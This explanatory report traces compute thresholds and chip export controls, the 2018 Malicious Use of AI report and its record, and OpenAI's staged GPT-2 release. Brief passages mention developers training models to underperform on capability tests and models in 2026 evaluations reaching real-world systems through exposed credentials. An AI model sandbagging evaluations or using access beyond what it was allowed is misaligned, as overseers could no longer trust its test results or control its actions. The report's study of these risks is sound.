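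In the United States the connection to OpenAI is stronger, but it mostly dates from 2023. That May, Brockman and Sutskever, two of the addendum's four authors, joined chief executive Sam Altman in proposing international inspections for AI projects above some threshold of capability or compute. In July, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors, including Brundage, O'Keefe and Hadfield, published a proposal for regulating the most advanced models. They gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a possible threshold, and the executive order used that number three months later.

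The order gave no source for its figure, and 10²⁶ is also the first round number above the largest training runs of 2023. The proposal could plausibly have influenced the White House, and "AI and Compute" could plausibly have made officials comfortable with thinking about AI in these units, especially after Clark presented the trend to Congress in 2019. But the case for the 2018 analysis rests on personal connections and timing, and much other work on compute appeared between the analysis and the order.

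### Chip export controls

The United States also governs AI through compute by controlling chip exports, but it does so to slow a rival's technological progress, particularly its military progress. In October 2022 it barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI, and restricted the equipment and software for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. These controls depend on the hardware's specifications and the buyer, whereas a compute threshold depends on how much computation went into a single model, whoever made it.

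Hwang had named export controls as a tool in March 2018, and Khan's research on the supply chain directly addressed where controls would be effective. Khan later worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. Georgetown therefore has a much better claim to influence here than OpenAI, whose analysis did not mention China, export controls or the supply chain. The US government had also restricted sales of sensitive technology for decades before anyone measured the computation used by neural networks.

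The two approaches overlap. The 2022 controls covered the sale of chips, but Chinese companies could still rent them through the cloud. Heim and others proposed requiring cloud companies to identify such customers, and Biden's executive order included a version of this for foreign customers training models above the threshold. In January 2025 his administration went further with the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that used 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for models. The Trump administration dropped it that May. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also addresses renting. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

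### The case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in July 2024. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and thought fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail.

Heim and Koessler accepted much of this. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict risk, but none of these links is perfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still preferred it as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because a company can estimate compute before training starts and cannot easily cut it without making the model worse. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until the model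 exists, and a developer can train the model to underperform on them. Heim and Koessler would use these tests after the initial filter, to decide what the developer must do about the models it selects.

This is a good argument for a duty to notify but a weaker one for the EU's approach. Under EU rules, the same threshold also triggers duties to assess risks, report incidents and maintain security, although a developer can contest the presumption.

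A harder problem is that developers can improve a model after its main training run with little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute, while fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, usually adds only about 1% to the total. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶. The EU and California count the extra compute, but this barely changes the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out and test the improved model instead.

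Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, creates a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer of the small model does not have to count the compute used to train the large one. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

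Developers and users can also spend more compute when they run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a 2025 paper, argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. Adding that compute to the total would not work well, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. The effect has limits, since a model as capable as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. Erben and colleagues replied that thresholds for developers need not cover what happens downstream. That settles who is responsible for the extra compute, but regulators worried about dangerous abilities would still need a way to find them. The gap is probably growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents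 had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

People who favour thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But compute is also getting cheaper, which favours raising it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. They also cited a study which found that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips had been doubling every 2.1 years. If that rate continued, the smaller run would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026, and a fixed threshold would cover more and more small companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI pointed out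 that regulators must either cope with that many models or keep raising the threshold.

Erben and colleagues thought compute was best suited to picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ and review it twice a year. Their approach depends on the most advanced models also being the ones trained with the most compute, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5.

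## What did the Malicious Use report predict and recommend, and how has it held up?

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors predicted that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, more frequent and better targeted. They were largely right about cyberattacks and fraud, but most of the evidence appeared after the five years they set out to cover. They worried most about terrorists and lone attackers using AI-guided drones, but armies have so far used such drones much more. Politicians quickly took up the report, and it probably shaped OpenAI's thinking about GPT-2.

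### What the authors covered

Brundage and Avin chaired the Oxford workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", on 19 and 20 February 2017. After talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, participants worked in groups on possible attacks and then on defences. A smaller group met on the second day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei took part, as did Amanda Askell and Michael Page, who were then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and later worked at OpenAI.

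The Malicious Use report considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. Its forecast therefore ran to early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The report defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

The Malicious Use report excluded accidents, in which an AI system does harm that nobody intended. It also excluded indirect harms, such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as a race to the bottom in which competitors cut their safety efforts to avoid falling behind. The authors called these excluded threats urgent, but thought researchers had paid less attention to deliberate attacks than to unintended problems like algorithmic bias.

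### How AI would change attacks

Their argument starts from six properties of AI:

- It is dual use. Software that finds flaws in programs helps the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.
- It is efficient and scalable. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and its owner can run more copies to do more of it.
- It can exceed human ability, as it does in chess and Go.
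- It can increase anonymity and psychological distance. Somebody who kills with an autonomous weapon need not be present or look at the victim.
- It spreads quickly. In 2018 other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks.
- It has weaknesses of its own. Attackers can corrupt the data a system learns from, or change a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.

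The Malicious Use report predicted three changes based on these properties. The first was that existing threats would expand, because more people could carry out attacks, attack more often, and profit from a wider range of victims. Its main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. Suppose each message takes $50 of somebody's time and one in 50 succeeds. Each success then costs $2,500, so only wealthy or important people are worth targeting. If AI cuts the cost of a message to 5 cents, each success costs $2.50 and almost anybody becomes a target. Anonymity and distance could also make people more willing to attack.

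The report also predicted new threats. Few people can imitate another person's voice convincingly, and no team of humans could steer every drone in a large swarm, but AI might do both. Attackers could also exploit flaws in the AI systems that others relied on.

Finally, the report predicted that the typical attack would change. Attackers usually have to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one. Automation weakens that trade-off, so attacks would become more effective and more finely targeted. They would also be harder to trace and would exploit the weaknesses of AI systems more often.

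The report applied this framework to three domains and illustrated each with short fictional scenarios. In a digital security scenario, large companies use AI to find and fix flaws in their software. A year or two later, criminals use the same methods to build WannaLaugh, a program that locks people's devices until they pay. It infects hundreds of millions of older phones, laptops and household gadgets, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each.

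In the Malicious Use report's physical security scenario, a cleaning robot joins identical robots at a German ministry and sweeps the corridors until it recognises the finance minister, then approaches her and explodes. Investigators trace it to a shop, where the buyer paid in cash. In the political security scenario, a man called Avinash posts angry rants about corruption and orders materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs. The police arrest him at work the next day because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him.

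### What they recommended

The report's four main recommendations were broad. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. AI research should borrow good practices from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as red teaming from computer security. And a wider range of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses and the general public.

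The authors put their more specific ideas into four areas for further research, mostly as questions:

- Learning from cybersecurity: red teaming, mathematical proofs that a system will behave as intended, confidential reporting of flaws, and secure hardware. They wondered, for example, about a chip that would not let anyone copy a trained model without first deleting the original.
- Exploring different openness models: pre-publication risk assessment, central access licensing, and sharing sensitive results only with trusted organisations.
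- Promoting a culture of responsibility: ethics education, professional standards and protection for whistleblowers.
- Developing technological and policy solutions: privacy tools, shared AI defences, new laws, and monitoring of AI-relevant resources such as hardware, talent, code and data.

Pre-publication risk assessment means asking what could happen if a new capability became widely available, and using the answer to decide how much to publish. The Malicious Use report describes openness as a scale, from a vague description of the result, through an outline of the program, to the full source code, a trained model and a tutorial. The more researchers share, the less skill others need to reproduce the capability. The report gives software that imitates a particular person's voice as an example of something that might be too risky to publish in full.

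With central access licensing, customers use a capability through a remote service and never receive the underlying code. The provider can forbid harmful uses and limit how fast anyone uses it, which makes mass phishing less profitable. The Malicious Use report also listed three drawbacks: attackers might reconstruct a model by studying its answers, well-meaning researchers would lose access to the technology, and a few organisations would control AI services. Some workshop participants thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

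Monitoring had precedents in the international control of nuclear material and chemical plants. Computing hardware was the obvious thing to monitor for AI. The authors asked whether a public database of the world's computing resources was feasible, whether it should include games consoles, and whether it might encourage a wasteful race to own the most.

### Cyberattacks: later than expected, then fast

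In early 2018 the authors knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. Their examples came from security researchers, such as a system from the company ZeroFox that wrote tailored tweets and persuaded many recipients to click a link. They thought criminals would follow soon, and cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

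A clear increase in AI-assisted cyberattacks came more than eight years after the report, though there were serious cases earlier. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since that September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

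These attacks fit the report's first prediction, that existing threats would expand, much better than its second, that new ones would appear. The NCSC found that AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. Richard Horne, its chief executive, said there could be an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months because attackers can now find and exploit old vulnerabilities on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

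The most advanced models can break into a simulated company network without human help. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security than AISI's earlier test networks and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of compute.

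The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also tested them with their cyber safeguards off, so customers of the public versions could not expect the same results.

The Malicious Use report predicted that hacking tools would eventually outperform people, "though perhaps not for some time". That caution was reasonable, because the winner of a 2016 contest for automated hacking systems, held by the US agency DARPA, did poorly when it later faced human experts. Even specialists underestimated how quickly this would change. AISI measures the length of the security tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then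 beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Zero Energy result also surprised AISI, as Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported.

AI capabilities have spread more slowly than the Malicious Use report suggested, at least for the best models. In 2018 researchers could copy an algorithm in days, but matching a leading model now takes a lot of money and compute. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. It later found smaller gaps, but did not know whether open models would catch up as quickly with the latest jumps in ability. Attackers don't seem to need the best models, though. The NCSC found them combining hacking software with cheap open models, or buying access to closed models from illegal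 resellers. Such resellers are a problem for central access licensing, which depends on providers knowing who their customers are.

The authors were cautiously hopeful about defence, expecting defenders to win where a solution was visible, needed little coordination and suited the incentives of the people involved. For example, they thought software companies could use AI to find their own flaws before attackers did. This is happening on a large scale. Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The British government is also trying out leading models for its own defence, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes.

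But a fix only helps the people who install it. WannaLaugh did most of its damage to older devices, and Horne worried about weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years. Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, argued that attackers also have an advantage because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely.

During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. These were accidents, since the testers had not set out to attack anyone. The Malicious Use report had excluded accidents and assumed that a harmful intrusion would start with someone who wanted to cause it.

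### Fraud, persuasion and surveillance

Voice fraud arrived early. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that criminals had used software to imitate an executive's voice and steal €220,000 from a British energy company. The Malicious Use report also suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as somebody else on a video call. In early 2024, about a year past the report's five-year horizon, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues.

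The Malicious Use report's forecasts about elections have held up less well. It described realistic videos of leaders making inflammatory remarks, and personalised messages aimed at voters in swing districts. Both are now possible, and there have been some clear cases of deception, such as the automated calls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. But the expected surge in AI-generated misinformation did not happen that year. Meta found that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024.

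AI persuasion also seems to depend less on personal tailoring than the Malicious Use report implied. The report predicted that AI systems would study each person and find the right message at the right moment. In an experiment published in Science in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, but tailoring the arguments to the individual added very little. The models did best when they packed their answers with factual claims, and the most persuasive ones tended to be less accurate. If this holds outside experiments, propagandists need less personal data than the report implied, and protecting privacy will do less to stop them.

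The Malicious Use report correctly predicted that good forgeries would let people dismiss real evidence. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI.

The Malicious Use report was weaker on who would suffer most from fake video. "Deepfakes", which put one person's face on another's body, spread online while the report was being finished, mainly in pornography. The report discussed them under political security, as an early sign that people might stop trusting what they see. The most common harm has been to the people in the videos, usually women. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornographic. In 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish such images without consent.

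Governments do use AI for surveillance, as the Malicious Use report predicted, though some of this was already happening when it was published. Language models have since added to this surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries. The users claimed that the tool sent its reports to the Chinese security services.

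### Drones

The authors expected attackers to have the advantage here for some time. Drones were cheap and widely available, while defences such as radar, nets and lasers were expensive and protected only a few important places. They were especially worried that small groups and individuals could carry out precise, long-range attacks that had once required cruise missiles. The Islamic State was already using hobby drones to drop explosives.

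Two incidents soon seemed to support the report's predictions, though neither depended on AI. In *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, Belfield, a co-author of the report, cited Venezuela's claim that someone had tried to assassinate its president with drones, and the drone sightings at London's Gatwick airport, which the police failed to deal with for several days. Belfield thought the Venezuelan claim was probably propaganda.

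Since 2022 the Russian and Ukrainian armies have been the largest users of small attack drones. Human pilots still fly most of them, but both sides have added software that can guide a drone when jamming cuts its radio link. The authors had named jamming as one reason attackers might want autonomy. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones, smuggled into Russia in trucks, to attack several air bases. According to Ukraine's security service, software could keep a drone on its planned route if the pilot lost the signal. This was the cheap, precise, long-distance attack that the authors had described, but a state carried it out after more than a year of preparation.

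The ministry's cleaning robot has no well-known counterpart in real life, and doctored road signs that make self-driving cars crash are still mostly a research topic. The Malicious Use report noted that much of robotics had improved far more slowly than image recognition or game playing, which helps explain why its physical scenarios look the furthest off.

### Who took the report up

Hundreds of outlets around the world covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and its admirers included Rory Stewart, then a British justice minister, and Mick Ryan, an Australian major general, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's page on the report. Belfield wrote that the authors went on to advise several governments, companies and civil society groups, but he did not name any policy that changed as a result.

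Two parliamentary documents offer firmer evidence. The House of Lords committee on AI discussed the Malicious Use report in April 2018, two months after it came out. The committee recommended that universities and research councils refuse to fund AI researchers who had not considered how others might misuse their work. This is close to the report's second recommendation, although the committee had also heard from many other witnesses.

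Clark had recommended the report to a US House subcommittee. When the subcommittee published its own paper on AI that September, "malicious use" was one of its four main concerns, alongside jobs, privacy and bias. The timing and wording make it likely that the report influenced the paper, but neither document created a binding rule.

"Malicious use" has since become a standard category of AI risk. In January 2025, a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report, which divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Malicious Use report had made almost the same division in 2018, separating deliberate attacks from accidents and "system-level threats". OpenAI also calls its regular reports on banned accounts *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. The label is ordinary English, though, so others could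 easily have chosen it themselves. The 2025 report also put biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, whereas none of the 2018 scenarios involved them.

The report's closest connection is with GPT-2. When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of the model a year after the report, it in effect assessed the risks before publication and chose a point on the report's scale of openness. Belfield listed the decision among the promising developments since the report. By then Brundage and Askell had joined Clark and Amodei at OpenAI, so four people from the Oxford workshop were at the company. The report's own influence is harder to judge, since the same people might have given the same advice without having written it.

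### Criticism and replies

Many of the objections in 2018 were about exaggeration. Vice pointed out that AI could win at Go but still had trouble telling a turtle from a gun. The University of Cambridge's press release, reposted as *International Experts Sound The Alarm On The Malicious Use of AI*, invited such objections. It described a "clear and present danger" and forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and the misuse of drones over the next decade, twice the period that the report had studied. In the same release, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge co-author, responded to the general suspicion of hype by saying that hype had outrun fact for decades but no longer did.

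The Malicious Use report acknowledged that it had no documented AI attacks to cite, that some of its scenarios might not become possible within five years, and that its authors disagreed about many things. The sceptics had the stronger case on cyberattacks until about 2025, but they have been losing the argument since.

The charge of speculation is harder to answer, because the authors gave almost no probabilities, quantities or dates. A reader in 2023 could not have said whether most of their forecasts had failed. Their most confident prediction was that malicious use of AI would grow along with all other use of AI, which is true of nearly any popular technology. They anticipated this criticism and argued that uncertainty was no reason to delay precautions. That is reasonable for precautions that take little effort, such as red teaming, but restrictions on research have real drawbacks, so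 the case for them depends on how likely the harm is.

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that studies of misuse should measure marginal risk, meaning how much harm a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They found that most studies of open-weight models had not done this. The Malicious Use report had not measured it either, and compared AI with human labour only in general terms.

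Some people also worried that the report would give companies an excuse for secrecy. AI researchers usually published their papers and often their code, which helped others check the work and build on it. The report agreed that this openness had clear benefits. It asked whether some findings should stay private, without proposing a rule, and warned that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for more secrecy than necessary. It called for anyone who withheld research to explain why in public, so that others could judge whether the real motive was commercial. OpenAI was suspected of a commercial motive when it announced GPT-2.

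## How did the staged release of GPT-2 work, and was it justified?

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and used the time between releases to study how people might misuse it. The delay was a reasonable precaution given what the company knew in February 2019, because it hindered researchers fairly little and nobody can recall a published model. But it offered weak protection, since other groups could train a similar model for about $50,000 and OpenAI had almost no way of seeing misuse by governments. The staged release was partly practice for releasing more powerful models. In 2025, OpenAI and its former head of policy research disagreed publicly about the thinking behind it.

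### February: one small model

In its February announcement, OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine for GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or fake posts for social media, and producing spam and phishing messages. People were already doing all of these things by hand, but OpenAI worried that a language model would make them much cheaper.

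The full model was impressive for its time but unreliable. OpenAI said it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the samples were reasonable. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. But it was easy to steer. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, it could write new ones with a chosen star rating and product type, which is close to what a seller of fake reviews would want.

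OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It kept back the three larger models, the training data and the training code. (It first gave the sizes of the smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them to 124, 355 and 774 million, so articles from 2019 often use different numbers.)

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, but it hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. The plan to release the larger models one at a time first appeared in May.

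### May to November: the larger models

In May OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model and gave its approach a name, "staged release". It also began sharing the two largest models privately with researchers. It thought the 355-million model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one, and that many other groups could already train something similar. It had considered:

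- how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size of model
- how much human help the model needed
- how soon others were likely to reproduce and publish it
- signs of actual misuse, and what experts inferred about misuse that nobody could see
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as the review generator
- demand for the model for beneficial purposes
- advice from outside experts and people the release might affect.

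OpenAI did not say how much weight each factor carried or what result would have stopped the next release. Outsiders could not check whether the company had followed a rule, though they could see what kind of evidence mattered to it.

OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, the second-largest version of GPT-2, in August. By then, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet published a full-size model. OpenAI planned to release its own in a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind. In the post announcing the August release, it also said that new research on how convincing synthetic text could be had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

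OpenAI released the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Others had published larger models since August, including Google's T5, which had 11 billion. OpenAI said it was keeping to its original plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By then, the staging could no longer do much to keep powerful text generators away from anyone, and its remaining value was as an example.

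### Looking for misuse

Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and their colleagues described the research behind these decisions in a report published in August and updated with new results in November. They divided the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers. People in the lowest tier had little skill or money, and might be motivated by ideology or just curiosity. People in the middle tier could program moderately well and might build a malicious product, such as a tool for filling the web with spam. The top tier consisted of "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state hackers.

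OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums that people had used to spread disinformation or organise hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to the publicity in February. This discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases.

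How much this shows depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect any misuse. As an invented example, suppose there was a 20% chance that amateurs on these forums were misusing GPT-2, and an 80% chance that OpenAI would have noticed if they were. Finding nothing would cut the chance of misuse to about 5%. Suppose there was also a 20% chance that a government was misusing it, but only a 5% chance that OpenAI would have noticed. Finding nothing would cut that chance only to about 19%. So finding nothing was fairly good evidence about amateurs, who often plan in public, but almost no evidence about states.

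Solaiman and colleagues recognised this, writing that state groups were notoriously hard to monitor and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The monitoring also took place mostly before the full model was public, so it could not show how people would use that model. And anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see how it is used.

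OpenAI could see much more of how its models were used once customers had to access them through its own service. In May 2024 it reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. None seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. This doesn't mean that similar groups had used GPT-2 in 2019, since a government that already employed people to write propaganda would have gained little from a model whose output somebody had to read and sort.

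### The four partners

OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to the larger models. They received a model under a non-commercial agreement or used it through a secure interface, and some did both. The agreement limited partners to approved research, barred them from passing the model on, and required regular reports to OpenAI. Negotiating it took a lot of work, so OpenAI published a general version for other developers to use.

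- Cornell University studied how easily people believe disinformation written by language models.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its centre on terrorism and extremism, studied how extremists could use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after somebody had fine-tuned the model on specialised text.

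In its November announcement, OpenAI reported findings from Cornell and Middlebury but not from the other two partners. OpenAI chose the partners and approved their projects, so their scrutiny was not fully independent, but some of the results they reported were not reassuring. OpenAI also tested the model itself for gender, racial and religious bias, and said those tests were not comprehensive.

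In experiments at Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean ship and had it write the rest. They chose the best versions by hand, as a propagandist might, and asked people whether they found them credible. About 66% found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible, compared with about 75% for each of the two larger models. The larger models' results were statistically similar to the real article's. Quality varied even among the chosen articles, and one by the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the real article and anything by the full model.

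Choosing articles by hand hides how often a model fails. It also takes staff time, which somebody producing fake news in bulk would want to avoid. Kreps and McCain therefore ran another experiment in September and October 2019, using articles that software produced without human selection. They tested more articles and combined people's ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into a credibility score out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

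The last doubling in size had added only 0.19 points, less than a third of the gain from the previous step. Judging by their comments, many participants noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, which may be why the larger models' greater accuracy made little difference.

OpenAI said the small gap made it more inclined to release the full model. That makes sense if the question is how much harm the full model would add. But the same scores suggest that the model OpenAI released in August, before it had these results, already had most of the full model's ability to write credible articles. The experiments also measured only whether people found an article credible, not whether it changed their opinions or behavior.

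**Detection.** If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, websites could filter it out and publishing the model would be safer. OpenAI first tried a simple classifier based on how often single words and pairs of words appeared. Its accuracy fell as the models grew, and also depended heavily on how the model picked each word. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the user can let it choose from all of them or only the most likely ones. Restricting it to the 40 most likely words tends to make the text more coherent, but also more uniform and so easier to detect.

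| Detector | Text tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word classifier | 124M model, all words allowed | 88% |
| Simple word classifier | 1.5B model, all words allowed | 74% |
| Simple word classifier | 124M model, 40 likeliest words | 97% |
| Simple word classifier | 1.5B model, 40 likeliest words | 93% |
| GPT-2's own probabilities | 40 likeliest words | 83–85% |
| GPT-2's own probabilities | The same, after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews | 76% |
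| RoBERTa detector | 1.5B model | about 95% |

One detector used GPT-2 to calculate how probable a piece of text was. It was less accurate when the text came from a fine-tuned version of the model but the detector still used the original. An attacker could easily fine-tune the model.

The best detector used RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, which OpenAI trained to tell GPT-2's writing from ordinary web pages. It became more reliable when its training examples included text from the larger GPT-2 models and text generated using several ways of choosing words.

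OpenAI thought 95% accuracy was too low for a working detection system, which would need 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by real people, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be human-written. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag only 990 others.

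OpenAI concluded that websites would also need human judgement, public education and metadata, such as information about the accounts that posted the text. It published the RoBERTa detector with the full model to help researchers, but acknowledged that this would also help people trying to avoid detection.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on writing from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The models could produce propaganda for each position. Detection software often failed to identify the text as synthetic, but its results could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The researchers confirmed that extremists with the necessary skill could adapt the model, but did not find that any had done so.

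### Hype and reproducibility

Many AI researchers reacted angrily in February. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Researchers could not fully check OpenAI's results without the model, the data or the training code. They also could not build on the full model unless they could afford to train their own, which was hardest for university groups.

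Some critics called the announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI had let selected news outlets try the model while refusing it to most researchers (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Headlines then described an AI that was "too dangerous to release", one of which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called "overwrought". OpenAI had not used that phrase in its announcement, which described the model's faults and the company's doubts about its decision. But OpenAI could expect such headlines after showing journalists a model it would not publish. It also benefited from the attention, since it was about to set up a new company to attract investors.

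None of this proves that the concern about misuse was insincere. OpenAI spent nine months on partnerships, monitoring and detection research, which would have been a lot of work for a publicity stunt, and much of what it published during that time made the model look less alarming.

*The Gradient*, an online magazine about AI, published an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. It later published *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the company. Some people had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which also makes fakes possible and which society has learned to live with. The article replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

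The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, questioned how much protection withholding the model offered. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he said he did not know whether OpenAI should have released it, but he argued for release because he thought that side of the debate had received little careful attention. From the model's size and the price of renting chips, he estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A state or a serious criminal group could easily afford this, so withholding the model would mainly stop people with little money, who were also the least able to do much harm with it.

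### The copies

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* explains that he trained it for about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips. He thought OpenAI's caution was misplaced. An hour's conversation with OpenAI's staff did not change his mind, but a later one with Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, did. Shlegeris argued that the main issue was future systems rather than GPT-2 itself. Somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous one, he said, and researchers needed to be used to holding back by then.

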